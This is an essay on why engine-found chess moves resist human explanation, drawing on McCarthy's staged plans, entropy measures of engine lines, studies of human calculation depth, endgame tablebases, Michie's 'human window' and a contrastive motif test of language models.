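A move can sometimes have a short explanation even when the search tree is wide. Berliner used a king-and-pawn endgame to show why programs needed a strategy. White has a pawn on f6, two steps from promotion, and the other pawns are blocked. The programs of the time searched five plies and would have moved White's king to the centre, with no plan for what to do next. The winning plan is to walk the king around the left side of the pawns and capture Black's pawn on e6.

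In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), the computer scientist John McCarthy worked out how a person might justify this plan. Black's king has to stay within a group of eight squares to stop the f-pawn from becoming a queen, and from there it cannot prevent White's king from reaching c5. White's king can then go to d6 and win the pawn on e6, which takes at most ten moves altogether. McCarthy added that if White's king started further away, on h3, the capture would take 14 moves but the problem would be no harder for a person.

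The player doesn't need to know which of the eight squares Black's king is on during the walk to c5. If Black's king had three moves available at each turn, a five-move walk would produce 3^5 = 243 lines. McCarthy replaces them with a "condensed move tree" that has two branches at this stage. In one, Black's king stays within the eight squares and White's king reaches c5. In the other, Black's king leaves them and White advances the pawn.

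The same saving is possible whenever a plan passes through intermediate goals. Suppose the 20-ply plan with three replies at each turn has five goals, one after every two turns. Reaching each goal takes 3² = 9 lines, so the whole proof takes 5 × 9 = 45 lines instead of 59,049. In general, a plan with k stages, m turns in each stage and b replies at each turn needs

k × b^m lines instead of b^(k × m).

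This works only if the next stage succeeds from every position that meets the previous goal. "White's king is on c5 and Black's king is guarding against the pawn" meets this condition, but "White has a slightly better position" doesn't, because what White should do next depends on details the description leaves out. McCarthy cites a 1968 program by his student Barbara Huberman that played three basic endgames in stages. At each stage, it had to reach a position that counted as better than the last one, whatever the opponent did.

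Small changes to a position can break a plan of this kind. McCarthy found that adding a white pawn on a6 and a black pawn on a7 stopped White's king from following the planned route, although White could still win. Berliner noted that a white pawn on b4 and a black pawn on b5 would make the position a draw. "Walk around the left side and take the pawn" explains the original position well, but a learner also needs to know what makes the plan work.

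Engine moves therefore fall into three cases:

- **A short forced line.** AlphaZero's rook move to d1 is an example. The opponent has few replies, so the principal variation is close to a proof and also serves as the explanation.
- **A long line with intermediate goals.** Short's king march and the walk to e6 belong here. The principal variation may hide the plan, but a person can state its goals and say why the opponent cannot stop it.
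- **A long line without such goals.** Every move may be correct, and the win may even be certain, but no description much shorter than the tree itself justifies the moves. The clearest candidates come from solved endgames.

People often can't tell whether a quiet move serves a goal that nobody has noticed or serves none at all. How an engine finds the move doesn't settle the question. McCarthy asked several entrants in the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship to run their programs on Berliner's endgame, and all the programs solved it within 20 seconds. They used brute force and a table of positions they had already examined, but none of the goals that make the plan easy for a person to understand.

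## How hard engine lines are for people to follow

A person can't settle a position by brute force the way those programs settled Berliner's endgame. Someone who plays through an engine's line has to judge at each ply whether a different move would have done as well. The answer is obvious at every ply in some lines and at hardly any in others. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy (2025) proposes a way to measure that difference. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied a related question, how far ahead players calculate.

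### Measuring a line by its entropy

Barthelemy's measure starts from the lead of the best move over the second-best, written Δ, in the engine's own scores. The chance that a player finds the best move at one ply is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is the player's resolution, meaning roughly how small a difference between two moves the player can detect. If the two moves score the same, p is 50%, which is a coin toss. If the lead equals Δ₀, p is 73%, and it approaches 100% as the lead grows.

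To find the whole line, the player has to find the best move at every ply, including the opponent's. The chances therefore multiply, and Barthelemy defines the entropy of a line of n plies as

S = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ.

Each ply adds between 0 bits, when the best move is obvious, and 1 bit, when the choice is a coin toss. The chance of finding the entire line is 2^−S, where S is the total number of bits. Information theorists usually call S surprisal and keep "entropy" for an average over all possible outcomes.

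Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 50 centipawns for an intermediate player. If the best move leads by 300 centipawns at every ply of an eight-ply line, Δ/Δ₀ is 6 and p, the probability that the player finds the best move, is 99.75%. Each ply adds 0.0036 bits of entropy, or about 0.03 bits for the line. If the best move leads by only 10 centipawns at each ply, p falls to 55%, each ply adds 0.86 bits, and the line has 6.9 bits. An expert, with Δ₀ set at 10 centipawns, finds the best move at each ply of the second line 73% of the time, which lowers the line's entropy to 3.6 bits.

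The same arithmetic works for longer lines:

| Lead at every ply | Δ₀ | Entropy, 8 plies | Entropy, 20 plies | Chance of finding all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 centipawns | 50 (intermediate) | 0.03 bits | 0.07 bits | 95% |
| 10 centipawns | 50 (intermediate) | 6.9 bits | 17.3 bits | 1 in 157,000 |
| 10 centipawns | 10 (expert) | 3.6 bits | 9.0 bits | 1 in 526 |

Extending the first line from 8 plies to 20 barely makes it harder to follow. On this measure, length matters only when the choices along the way are close.

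### Entropy in tournament games

Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games in the 2023 World Rapid Championship. Stockfish 16 supplied the scores, searching to depths of 20 to 30, and each line ran for eight plies. A line counted as hard if its entropy exceeded 4 bits, which corresponds to 16 equally likely outcomes. Barthelemy chose this threshold partly because earlier psychological research found that people are most comfortable with 2 or 3 bits.

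About 64% of the positions scored within 100 centipawns of equality. For experts, hard lines were most common in that range, with a sharp peak near zero, and became much rarer once one side was clearly ahead. For beginners (Δ₀ = 100) and intermediate players, hard lines were common at almost any score between −400 and +400. Experts' average entropy was around 4 bits in the opening, lower through the middle of the game, and higher again after about ply 100, while beginners' average stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout.

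However, every position came from the games of elite players, and the beginner, intermediate and expert levels differ only in the value of Δ₀ used in the formula. Experts were given a smaller Δ₀, which lowers the entropy of any line in which the best move has a lead, so their entropy was bound to be lower. The peak near equality is more informative because it depends on how far apart the engine's scores were, but it may be partly due to measuring those scores in pawns. When one side is winning easily, two good moves can differ by half a pawn with almost no effect on the result, yet the formula treats the choice between them as clear.

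The Δ₀ values and the 4-bit threshold are assumptions, and together they determine which lines count as hard. If the best move has the same lead at all eight plies, the line counts as hard when that lead is below 0.88 × Δ₀, which is 88 centipawns for a beginner, 44 for an intermediate player and about 9 for an expert. Barthelemy took only the order of magnitude of Δ₀ from an earlier study of players' decisions, but the experts' peak remained when Δ₀ rose from 10 to around 30.

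No one tested whether players understood the lines, either. The formula estimates the chance that a player finds the moves, but a reader of engine output already has them. Barthelemy links entropy to understanding by treating it as a proxy for mental effort, because a player following a line has to rule out the alternatives and hold them in memory. That is plausible, but high entropy can also mean that several moves are about equally good. In the line with leads of 10 centipawns, a player who picks the second-best move at all four turns gives up roughly 40 centipawns in total, while a single such choice in the line with leads of 300 gives up 300. A player may therefore have less than a 1% chance of reproducing the first line and still play the position well.

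This measure can be misleading, as in Berliner's king-and-pawn endgame. If an engine scores Black's losing king moves about equally, each of Black's turns adds close to a full bit, but a person who uses McCarthy's argument can ignore which move Black chooses.

The formula can also make the opposite error and rate a hard move as easy. A move that leads by a wide margin in the engine's score after a long search can still be hard to see. Some very strong players missed the rook move to b5 that Aagaard discusses. If no other move came close, the formula would rate it as almost impossible to miss. The formula also compares only the top two moves, so it counts a choice among five equally good moves as one bit, the same as a choice between two, when it should count it as 2.3 bits.

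Entropy therefore measures two of the suspected obstacles, the length of a line and the number of close alternatives, but not whether the moves serve a goal a person could name.

### How far players calculate

In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), first published in Dutch in 1946, De Groot asked why masters find good moves that weaker players overlook. His think-aloud sessions gave little support to the idea that masters look further ahead. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, tabulates the results for one position. The longest lines of five world-class grandmasters averaged 6.8 plies, and those of five expert-strength players, at least two titles below them, averaged 6.6. The grandmasters mentioned about 35 positions and the experts about 31. But the grandmasters' moves averaged 4.8 points out of 5 for quality, against 2.6 for the experts' moves.

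Gobet gave the same position to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels, ranging from ordinary club players to International Masters. They had up to 30 minutes to choose a move while thinking aloud, and they could not touch the pieces. The average depth of their lines did rise with skill:

| Level | Rating | Average depth | Average longest line | Positions mentioned | First moves considered |
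|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2200–2450 | 5.0 plies | 9.1 plies | 58 | 3.2 |
| Experts | 2000–2200 | 4.6 plies | 8.9 plies | 58 | 4.8 |
| Class A | 1800–2000 | 3.7 plies | 9.0 plies | 57 | 6.5 |
| Class B | 1600–1800 | 2.9 plies | 6.1 plies | 34 | 4.8 |

Average search depth increases by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points. At that rate, a master would need another 5,000 points to average 20 plies, which is more than the whole span of human ratings. The players differed more clearly in which moves they looked at. Masters considered half as many first moves as Class A players and tended to return to the same move rather than jump between moves.

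These averages come from a single, unusually manageable position. According to Gobet, a player with enough knowledge could see that White was winning without looking more than nine plies ahead in any line. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used complex positions and found that stronger players searched much deeper, faster and more widely than weaker ones. Some of the strong masters' figures were ten times higher than in earlier studies, and Campitelli and Gobet concluded that those studies had "vastly underestimated" how much experts can search.

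Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, suggest how to reconcile the results. De Groot had mostly compared grandmasters with players who were already strong, which may have hidden the effect of skill. Experts also seem to adjust to the task, relying mainly on recognising familiar patterns when a position is simple or time is short, and calculating extensively when a position is complex and they have time. Connors, Burns and Campitelli later repeated de Groot's experiment in *Expertise in complex decision making*, using two positions and 22 players, including six grandmasters. The grandmasters and International Masters searched faster than the weaker players, and everyone searched substantially faster than players in the older studies, but the results still supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

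Think-aloud studies can miss part of what players do. Gobet suggests that a strong player may run through several plies of a familiar sequence without much conscious search, and these moves could easily go unspoken. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, avoided this problem by estimating depth from the moves people chose. Their game was a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They wrote a program that scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and searches the most promising continuations first. They designed it to make mistakes by overlooking features at random and adding noise to its scores. They then adjusted the program until its choices matched each person's as closely as possible, and took the length of its principal variation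 as that person's planning depth.

The best match came at a depth of four to six plies. Depth increased by about a quarter of a ply per session among 30 people who played five sessions. Their playing strength rose by about 90 rating points, and the researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

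Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that the four to six moves in their estimate are not equally definite. Noise builds up along each line their program searches, so the program plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely. It often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and when the researchers let it stop earlier, the estimated depth fell. People given 20 seconds per move planned deeper than those given five but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more features.

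*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary, notes that the game is also much simpler than chess. Even so, planning a few moves ahead in it takes a lot of work. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a similar program to represent an experienced player, and that program searches only about five plies deep after expanding the search tree 636 times. Experiments on planning seldom require people to look much further ahead than this. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people traced a path through a grid to collect gems, with no opponent, and the hardest problems required planning eight gems ahead.

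### When the benefit is 20 plies away

A benefit 20 plies away is about four times as deep as the average line Gobet's masters reported, and six plies deeper than their longest. Most players who choose a quiet move with such a benefit have probably not calculated that far. But 20 plies is not an absolute limit. The queen sacrifice that Berliner expected nearly all masters to solve ran to 19 plies, almost all of them forced, and Campitelli and Gobet's results are consistent with strong players calculating much further than usual when they have a reason to.

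The number of branches limits people more than the depth of a line does. To prove the 20-ply plan in the earlier example fully, a player needs a prepared move in 29,524 positions. Gobet's masters went through 4.8 positions a minute, so they would need more than 100 hours to look at each position once. Players ten times as fast would still need over ten hours. If the plan breaks into five intermediate goals, a player needs a prepared move in only 20 positions, which a master could look at in about four minutes.

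Strong players can also know that a distant benefit exists without calculating it. Chassy and Gobet estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. They describe this knowledge as compiled search, because it condenses decades of other people's analysis into moves that a player can learn. A master can therefore correctly play a quiet opening move whose benefit comes 20 plies later without being able to say what the benefit is. Anand recalls finding correct moves that he couldn't explain, which suggests that something similar happens outside the opening.

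*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* starts from the idea that people have limited mental resources, so they decide when further calculation is worthwhile. When two quiet moves differ by nine centipawns, as in Henkes's example, more calculation is unlikely to change the result of a game between people. A player who stops calculating at that point may be using time sensibly, but will not learn why the engine prefers one of the moves.

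Someone studying with an engine can step through 20 plies in seconds and see each position on the board, whereas Gobet's players had to imagine every position. The person using the engine still has to judge the final position. Gobet argues that for an expert "When to stop searching?" matters more than how to search as deeply as possible, because an expert can stop as soon as a position is familiar enough to evaluate. The deepest line in the Swiss experiment, 23 plies, came from a Class A player, not a master. Gobet attributes this to the player being unable to evaluate the positions along the way and having to continue until only a very simple endgame was left. Someone reading the line behind a quiet move often can't evaluate the positions either, and the engine's line may end long before the position becomes simple.

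## Solved endgames: perfect moves with and without a teachable plan

Programmers have worked out the exact result of every endgame position with few pieces, so nobody has to rely on an engine's judgement in these positions. If a person still can't see why a move is good, it isn't because the engine might be wrong.

### Working backwards from checkmate

A tablebase stores the exact result and best moves for every position with few pieces. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built one of the earliest, for king and queen against king and rook. Friedel (2018) reports Thompson's account of the method in *How God plays chess*. The program generates all 1.9 million legal positions and marks those where one side is in checkmate with 0. It takes back one move from each of these and marks the resulting positions with 1, since the player to move can give mate at once. Then it finds positions in which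 every legal move leads to a position marked 1, marks them with 2, and continues until it can number no more positions.

If d(P) is the number written on position P, and P′ stands for any position that can follow it, the rule is:

- where the loser is in checkmate, d(P) = 0;
- where the winner is to move, d(P) = 1 + the smallest d(P′);
- where the loser is to move, d(P) = 1 + the largest d(P′), provided that every P′ has a number.

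The winner therefore takes the shortest route and the loser the longest. The highest number in Thompson's table was 61 plies, or 31 moves by the side with the queen, counted until that side captures the rook or gives mate.

For any won position, such a table contains a whole proof tree, but someone who looks up the position gets only a move and a number, with no explanation of why the move works.

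Tables now exist for every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) gives the size of one complete set as about 140 terabytes and mentions a seven-piece position in which the losing side can put off mate until move 545. Programmers have started on eight-piece endings, but the extra piece can stand on any of 57 free squares, so a complete set would be many times larger.

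### A mate in 262 moves

In 1991 Lewis Stiller computed the first six-piece endings. One of them was rook and knight against two knights, which players had considered a draw. Stiller found a position in which White wins by force but captures nothing until move 243, when the rook takes a knight. Mate follows on move 246.

Stiller's program counted the moves to a winning capture rather than to mate, so on move 243 it took the knight even though a rook check would have led to mate one move sooner. In 2000 Thompson and Peter Karrer counted the moves to mate from the same position and got 262, or 523 plies. No six-piece ending has a longer mate.

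The moves are hard for a reader to follow. In the first 38 moves of Stiller's line, White's king moves to e4 six times, and the rook moves nine times, always to a square on the same file at the edge of the board. The king's fourth visit to e4 looks much like its first, even though White is making progress throughout, since the number in the table falls with every move.

Krabbé, who published the full line, wrote that a grandmaster would handle such an ending no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. This is a chess writer's untested impression. A grandmaster would surely avoid losing the rook to a simple knight fork, which a beginner might not. But avoiding blunders isn't enough to find the win, and Krabbé's point was that strong players have no idea what White is trying to do.

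### An endgame specialist against the database

John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, set out to learn a shorter win of this kind, with two bishops against a knight. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reprints his account. Players had believed since 1851 that Black could draw by placing the knight next to a corner square with the king beside it. Thompson computed the ending at Roycroft's suggestion, and the table showed that the bishops win from all but a few of about 250 million positions.

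Roycroft was a good choice of learner. He was a strong player but not a master, and he had studied endgames all his life. In an earlier test on rook against knight, he had played won positions without an inaccurate move, although nobody had fully understood that ending before a database existed for it.

The new experiment had two parts. In October 1984 Roycroft began preparing for the first. He could use any help he liked except the table, though he was allowed twelve lines that someone had already extracted from it. He then played against the table. In the second part he had unlimited access to the table and could look up every best move and the length of the remaining win for any position. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he did not master the whole ending but achieved "at least partial mastery".

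Roycroft's own description of one win of maximum length shows where the trouble lay. He divided it into five phases:

1. White frees a king or bishop that starts out restrained, which may take a dozen moves.
2. White gradually forces Black out of the centre, and Black sets up the old defensive formation near a corner. This takes about 14 moves.
3. White aims for one of only four positions that drive Black's king out of the formation and prevent Black from rebuilding it in any corner. This takes about eight moves.
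4. Black fights for freedom and often seems close to getting it. After more than 20 moves Black's king ends up at the edge of the board, near a corner, with the knight beside it.
5. White wins the knight in the last dozen moves or so.

In most of these phases, a player has something to aim for, and phase 3 has an exact list of targets. Roycroft could describe how phase 4 starts and ends, but not how White gets from one to the other. He wrote that no textbook contained these moves and that the play at times had an "excruciating slowness and mystery".

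Roycroft did not master the endgame, even with every correct answer available and plenty of time. He was only one learner, though, and a stronger player might have done better, so his result doesn't show what people in general can learn.

### Thirteen experts and a 71-move win

Michie and Hayes-Michie then chose queen against two bishops, an ending they expected to be harder. Roycroft sent a single 71-move win, the longest possible, to thirteen masters and endgame specialists, including the grandmasters John Nunn, Jan Timman, Pal Benko and Jon Speelman. He asked them to describe its main features, and they could divide it into phases if they saw any. Only three replied, all anonymously.

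One found no phases, only some recurring features, such as sudden queen moves to the far side of the board. Another compared the win to a sheepdog trial. White frees the king in 10 moves, squeezes Black's pieces from both sides for the next 33, and drives them towards a corner in the last 28, while preventing them from forming a fortress.

The third correspondent, who had extra information from the computer, also divided the win into phases but put the boundaries elsewhere, at about moves 5, 24 and 60. The correspondent recognised nearly all the individual manoeuvres but couldn't see how a player would find them in the right order, and suggested that there might be no orderly pattern: "We 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?"

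The experts also disagreed about White's king. The one who saw no phases thought the king did little, while the one who doubted the phases wrote that White couldn't win without bringing it forward. If the win had clear stages, experts looking at the same 71 moves should have agreed more. But there were only three replies, and each expert saw only one line. The invitation also included Roycroft's five phases for the other ending as a guide, which may have encouraged the experts to find phases in this one.

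### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, who ran this research, had been thinking about the problem since the 1970s. At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, two strong players tried to win with queen against rook while Thompson's table played the defence. They were Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion who wrote the king-and-pawn example, and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day. They failed repeatedly. According to Michie, whose account van Emden and Vellino quote at length in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, they then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence. Thompson couldn't tell them, because the table contained only moves.

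Michie compared two extreme ways of playing an endgame perfectly. One is to look up every move in a table. A person could do this with a thick enough book, but would learn nothing about why the moves work. The other is to calculate everything to the end from the rules of chess. A person can understand this procedure completely but can't carry it out, because short-term memory fails after a few layers of moves and replies.

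Methods between the extremes use some memory and some calculation. A player might learn a modest number of rules, each giving a goal for one type of position, and then calculate only as far as that goal. McCarthy's plan saved work in the same way. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of methods that a person can both understand and carry out.

The idea limits both how much calculation an explanation can require and how much people must remember. A three-stage plan is no use if reaching each stage takes 40 plies of calculation, and nobody could remember a plan with 5,000 small stages. Michie thought each task had to be investigated to find out whether it has a method within both limits, and he regarded endgames as a convenient place to practise. His wider concern was industrial control. Operators at a Dutch steel mill couldn't follow what an automatic system was doing, so they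 first interfered when it was working well and later failed to step in when it wasn't.

### Long wins that players learn

The mate with bishop and knight against a bare king takes up to 33 moves (65 plies), more than three times as long as the 20-ply plan discussed earlier. Nobody calculates it from start to finish, so players learn it in stages. White first drives Black's king to the edge of the board. The king heads for a corner of the colour the bishop can't attack, where White can't force mate, so White pushes it along the edge to a corner of the other colour, then traps and mates it there. At each stage, a player can tell whether the goal has been reached and can start the next stage without remembering how the position arose.

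Queen against rook is harder, as Berliner and Day discovered. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen against Belle, Thompson's chess machine, which used the table to defend with the rook. They started from one of the two positions where winning takes the full 31 moves. Under the fifty-move rule a game is drawn if 50 moves by each side pass without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 19 moves to spare. After 45 moves he saw that he wouldn't win in time and conceded the draw.

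Browne then studied the ending and tried again later that month from a different position. This time he captured the rook on the 50th move, the last one allowed. DavidMMIX points out in the Chess.com post *Browne v Belle* that Browne won by using zugzwang repeatedly in the final 16 moves. Thompson's table hadn't changed between the two games, but Browne had learned a method.

Friedel sat Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov down at a computer to try the ending, and they also failed, though they were in a hurry. He then set it to Peter Leko, a future grandmaster who was 14. Leko failed in the evening, worked out a strategy in his head while lying in bed, and won without a mistake at breakfast.

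Nunn later divided the ending into four phases. White brings up the king and drives Black's king towards the edge. Black tries to hold White's king back with the rook on the fourth rank, then the third and then the second, counting from the edge behind Black's king, and White has to break each defence in turn. White is aiming for a position that the French master François-André Danican Philidor published in 1777. If Black is to move there, the rook has to leave its king, and White can win it with a few checks wherever it goes. If White is to move, the queen returns to the same square in a few moves, reaching the same position with Black to move.

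The third-rank defence is the hardest to break, and Nunn considers that players must know the method beforehand. In the key position, the winning move is a quiet one that takes the queen off a dominating square and looks like a retreat. But it leaves the rook without a safe square on the third rank, so Black has to move the king, and the queen can then switch to the other side of the board with check. The move is baffling without an explanation, but one sentence is enough to explain its purpose. According to Nunn, a player needs to know only two such positions to break this defence.

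Knowing the phases doesn't guarantee success, because the calculation within a phase can still be difficult. In a 2006 game, the grandmaster Alexander Morozevich had a queen against Dmitry Jakovenko's rook, an endgame whose winning plan was available in books. On move 110 he could have won with a quiet queen move, but he gave a natural check that didn't help. On the next move he let Jakovenko force stalemate by sacrificing the rook.

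### Getting plans out of a table

Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that programs could extract concepts from databases and teach them to experts, even in endings that people could not master unaided. Their colleague Stephen Muggleton wrote a program, CIGOL, that invented concepts from examples and asked a person to name them. In one session a user showed it two illegal positions in which the kings stood next to each other. CIGOL first proposed a rule that was too general, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation between the kings' ranks, labelled "p39", which the user renamed "adjacent".

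This was a real concept derived from bare positions, but every chess player already knew it. The researchers had deliberately started with an easy problem, determining which positions are legal when one side has a king and rook and the other has only a king. Their results included nothing close to a plan for queen against two bishops.

In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) propose a method that automatically divides an endgame into stages with different objectives and learns a separate evaluation for each stage. A program then uses these evaluations in an ordinary search. Sadikov and Bratko want the program to reach its goals reliably, as a human expert does, rather than win as fast as possible, so that a person can learn from its games.

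The quickest win may be a poor lesson, because always following the shortest route in a table means abandoning a clear plan whenever an odd move saves one ply. Endgame books often recommend a slightly slower win that follows a system. The sceptical correspondent in the 71-move experiment also argued that players need an organised procedure rather than the shortest solution. So even when the perfect moves are incomprehensible, players may still have a win they can understand.

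Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko derived strategies from tablebases for people to use. In a related project on the bishop-and-knight mate, teachers worked with an algorithm to turn the procedure into concepts that could serve as textbook instructions. Experienced chess trainers judged the instructions very favourably, and a pilot experiment with students also went well. Players already knew how to teach this mate, however, so the project showed that a program can help to recover a known plan, but not whether it could find a new one.

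For the simplest of these endings, a rook and king against a king, researchers have proved a plan correct. In the strategy that *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* examines, White keeps shrinking the "room", the rectangle in which Black's king can move, and measures it by adding its length and width. A learner can work out this sum at the board, whereas nobody can read the tablebase's distance to mate off the position, though it also falls as White makes progress.

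### Length, branches and missing goals

| Endgame | Longest win | Counted to | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | 31 moves | Capture of the rook, or mate | Four, all taught |
| Bishop and knight against king | 33 moves | Mate | Three, all taught |
| Two bishops against knight | 66 moves | Capture of the knight, or mate | Five, one of them obscure |
| Queen against two bishops | 71 moves | Capture of a bishop, or mate | Disputed |
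| Rook and knight against two knights | 262 moves | Mate | None known |

Length does not seem to be the problem, although the longer wins in the table are the ones with missing or disputed stages. The fourth phase of Roycroft's ending is shorter than the mate with bishop and knight, which club players learn. That phase lasts a little over 20 moves, and the mate lasts up to 33.

Unlike Roycroft's fourth phase, the two teachable endings have a series of goals close enough together for a player to calculate from one to the next. The number of replies available to the defender doesn't explain the difference. A bare king has few moves, which could explain why that mate is easier to teach. But people also learn to win queen against rook, where the defender often has more choices than Roycroft's opponent did, because a rook can have as many as 14 moves and a knight never has more than eight.

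These endings therefore support the view that a long win can't be explained when nobody can name its intermediate goals. They are much weaker evidence that such goals don't exist. Stiller's calculation proves how long the win takes, but it doesn't prove that the win has no plan. Queen against rook looked nearly as mysterious in 1977, when Berliner and Day couldn't win it and Thompson couldn't tell them why. Yet Browne found enough of the ideas he needed within a month, and Leko did so within a night. Nunn (1993) includes interactive exploration to extend endgame theory among the uses of endgame databases, which is a way to look for such ideas deliberately.

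Few people have reason to look for concepts in Stiller's ending, because it hardly ever arises in play and the fifty-move rule would turn its longest wins into draws. Roycroft's fourth phase is a more serious case because a specialist did look, and he had the complete table. But he was one person working in the 1980s, and methods for finding concepts have improved since then. Researchers have now tried teaching grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero.

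It is also unclear how much these endings reveal about quiet middlegame moves, because most of the endings have no pawns. Pawns move slowly and often block each other, so they give a position lasting features that players can name, such as a weak pawn or an open file. McCarthy's plan for Berliner's endgame depended on blocked pawns. When only pieces remain, everything can move, and a plan has fewer fixed features to refer to, so middlegame moves may be easier to put into words than Stiller's. But nobody can check a middlegame plan against a table, and a persuasive but false one can go uncorrected for years, as Sadler's did.

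The largest difference concerns draws. Many quiet middlegame moves are probably choices between drawn positions, like the two moves in Henkes's example, but a tablebase ranks winning and losing moves by speed and does not rank drawing moves. Friedel recalls that in drawn positions Thompson's computer sometimes gave away its extra material because the result stayed the same. A human player would rather keep the queen and make the opponent find the right defence.

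## Explaining why one move is better than another

Nobody can look up a middlegame move in a table, and a full proof that the move is best is usually impractical. It is easier to explain why the move is better than one particular alternative. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in philosophy and psychology, argues that people who ask "why?" nearly always want this kind of answer, even if they don't mention the alternative. Such an answer can leave out what the two cases share. For example, having six legs is enough to explain why an animal is a beetle and not a spider, even though ants have six legs too.

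A reason that applies to both moves can't explain why one is better. For example, "it develops a piece" doesn't explain a choice between two moves that both develop a piece. Similarly, if Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot, that explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, which would also have cooled her.

Press and Golubev (2026) turned this idea into a test that a computer can mark, with motifs as the explanations. The test appears in *Explaining Chess and Go in Natural Language*, a revision of their paper on discovered motifs.

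### How the test works

1. Press and Golubev picked 100 positions at random, each from a different master game. In each position, Stockfish's best move scores between +75 and +125 centipawns for the player to move. The alternative scores between −125 and +50, and at least 75 below the best move. They left out forced mates, and also overwhelming advantages, where the explanation is often trivial.
2. Starting from each of the two moves, Stockfish played both sides for at least six plies and stopped at the first quiet position. In a quiet position, neither king is in check and neither side has an obvious way to win material.
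3. From there, they followed several good continuations for up to 12 more plies. They kept 12 quiet positions that follow the best move and preserve its advantage (the positives) and 12 that follow the alternative (the negatives).
4. They added eight "nearby negatives", which also follow the best move. In these, the player with the advantage later makes a weaker move and loses the advantage.
5. A language model, a program that writes text and computer code, sees four positives and four negatives. It writes a motif as a short function that returns True or False for any position.
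6. A computer runs the function on the other eight positives, the other eight negatives and the eight nearby negatives. The model has seen none of these.

A good motif is True for the positives and False for both kinds of negatives. If p, q and r are the shares of correct answers for positives, negatives and nearby negatives, then

score = min(p, q, r).

A function that always returned True would get every positive right but score 0, because it would get every negative wrong.

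The final positions come 8 to 26 plies after the starting position, so one motif can summarise where many long lines lead, without relying on a single principal variation. This approach can also help explain a move that prevents something, because the negatives show what the opponent achieves when the player chooses a different move. The null-move test gives similar information by making the player pass.

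However, the sampled continuations include only replies within 50 centipawns of the opponent's best one, so they would not show a plan like Short's king march, which succeeds only if the opponent makes much worse moves.

### The pawn on d6

In one of Press and Golubev's examples, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is True for the positives and False for the negatives, but it does little to explain why one move is better. The two captures lead to different pawn formations, and only one of them happens to include the pawn on d6.

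The problem appears in the nearby negatives, which also begin with the capture on d4, so Black still has the pawn on d6, but the advantage has gone. If the motif is right on all the positives and negatives but wrong on all the nearby negatives, its score is the lowest of the three shares, min(1, 1, 0) = 0. Their average would be 0.67.

Each nearby negative shares all but its last two plies with a continuation that keeps the advantage. This fits the philosopher Peter Lipton's principle, cited in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, that a contrast makes sense when the two cases share most of their history, so that the differences stand out.

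The nearby negatives can also make the test reject a good reason, because they count against any motif that outlasts the advantage. Suppose the best move leaves the opponent with an isolated pawn, and the player later loses the advantage with a careless king move. The pawn is still isolated, so the motif is True where it should be False, even though the pawn was a real reason for the original move. Neither of the last two plies can be a capture or a promotion, so most pawn weaknesses will survive them. Strategic moves rely on lasting features like these, so this part of the test may underrate strategic explanations in particular.

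### What language models wrote

Press and Golubev gave the test to eight language models. They first asked each model directly for three motifs per position, then used BinProp, their method for building a collection of reusable motifs and choosing three from it. A position's score is normally the average score of its motifs that fit the example positions at least half the time.

| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
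|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Average | 0.079 | 0.235 |

When asked directly, the models mostly described incidental features of the positions, although the instructions told them to look for general chess concepts. One motif from Fable 5 required White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5. One from Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. Both motifs matched all eight example positions, but they also matched every nearby negative example and scored 0.

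A few direct answers were much better. One motif from Opus 5 was True when White had a pawn past the middle of the board and Black had no knight or bishop in White's half. Another, from GPT-5.5, was True when an advanced white bishop attacked a square next to Black's king. Each scored 0.875, which means it was right on at least seven of the eight positions in every group. So the models could produce useful motifs, but seldom did so from eight examples. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of test and also found that models covered only a limited share of experts' strategic and tactical ideas.

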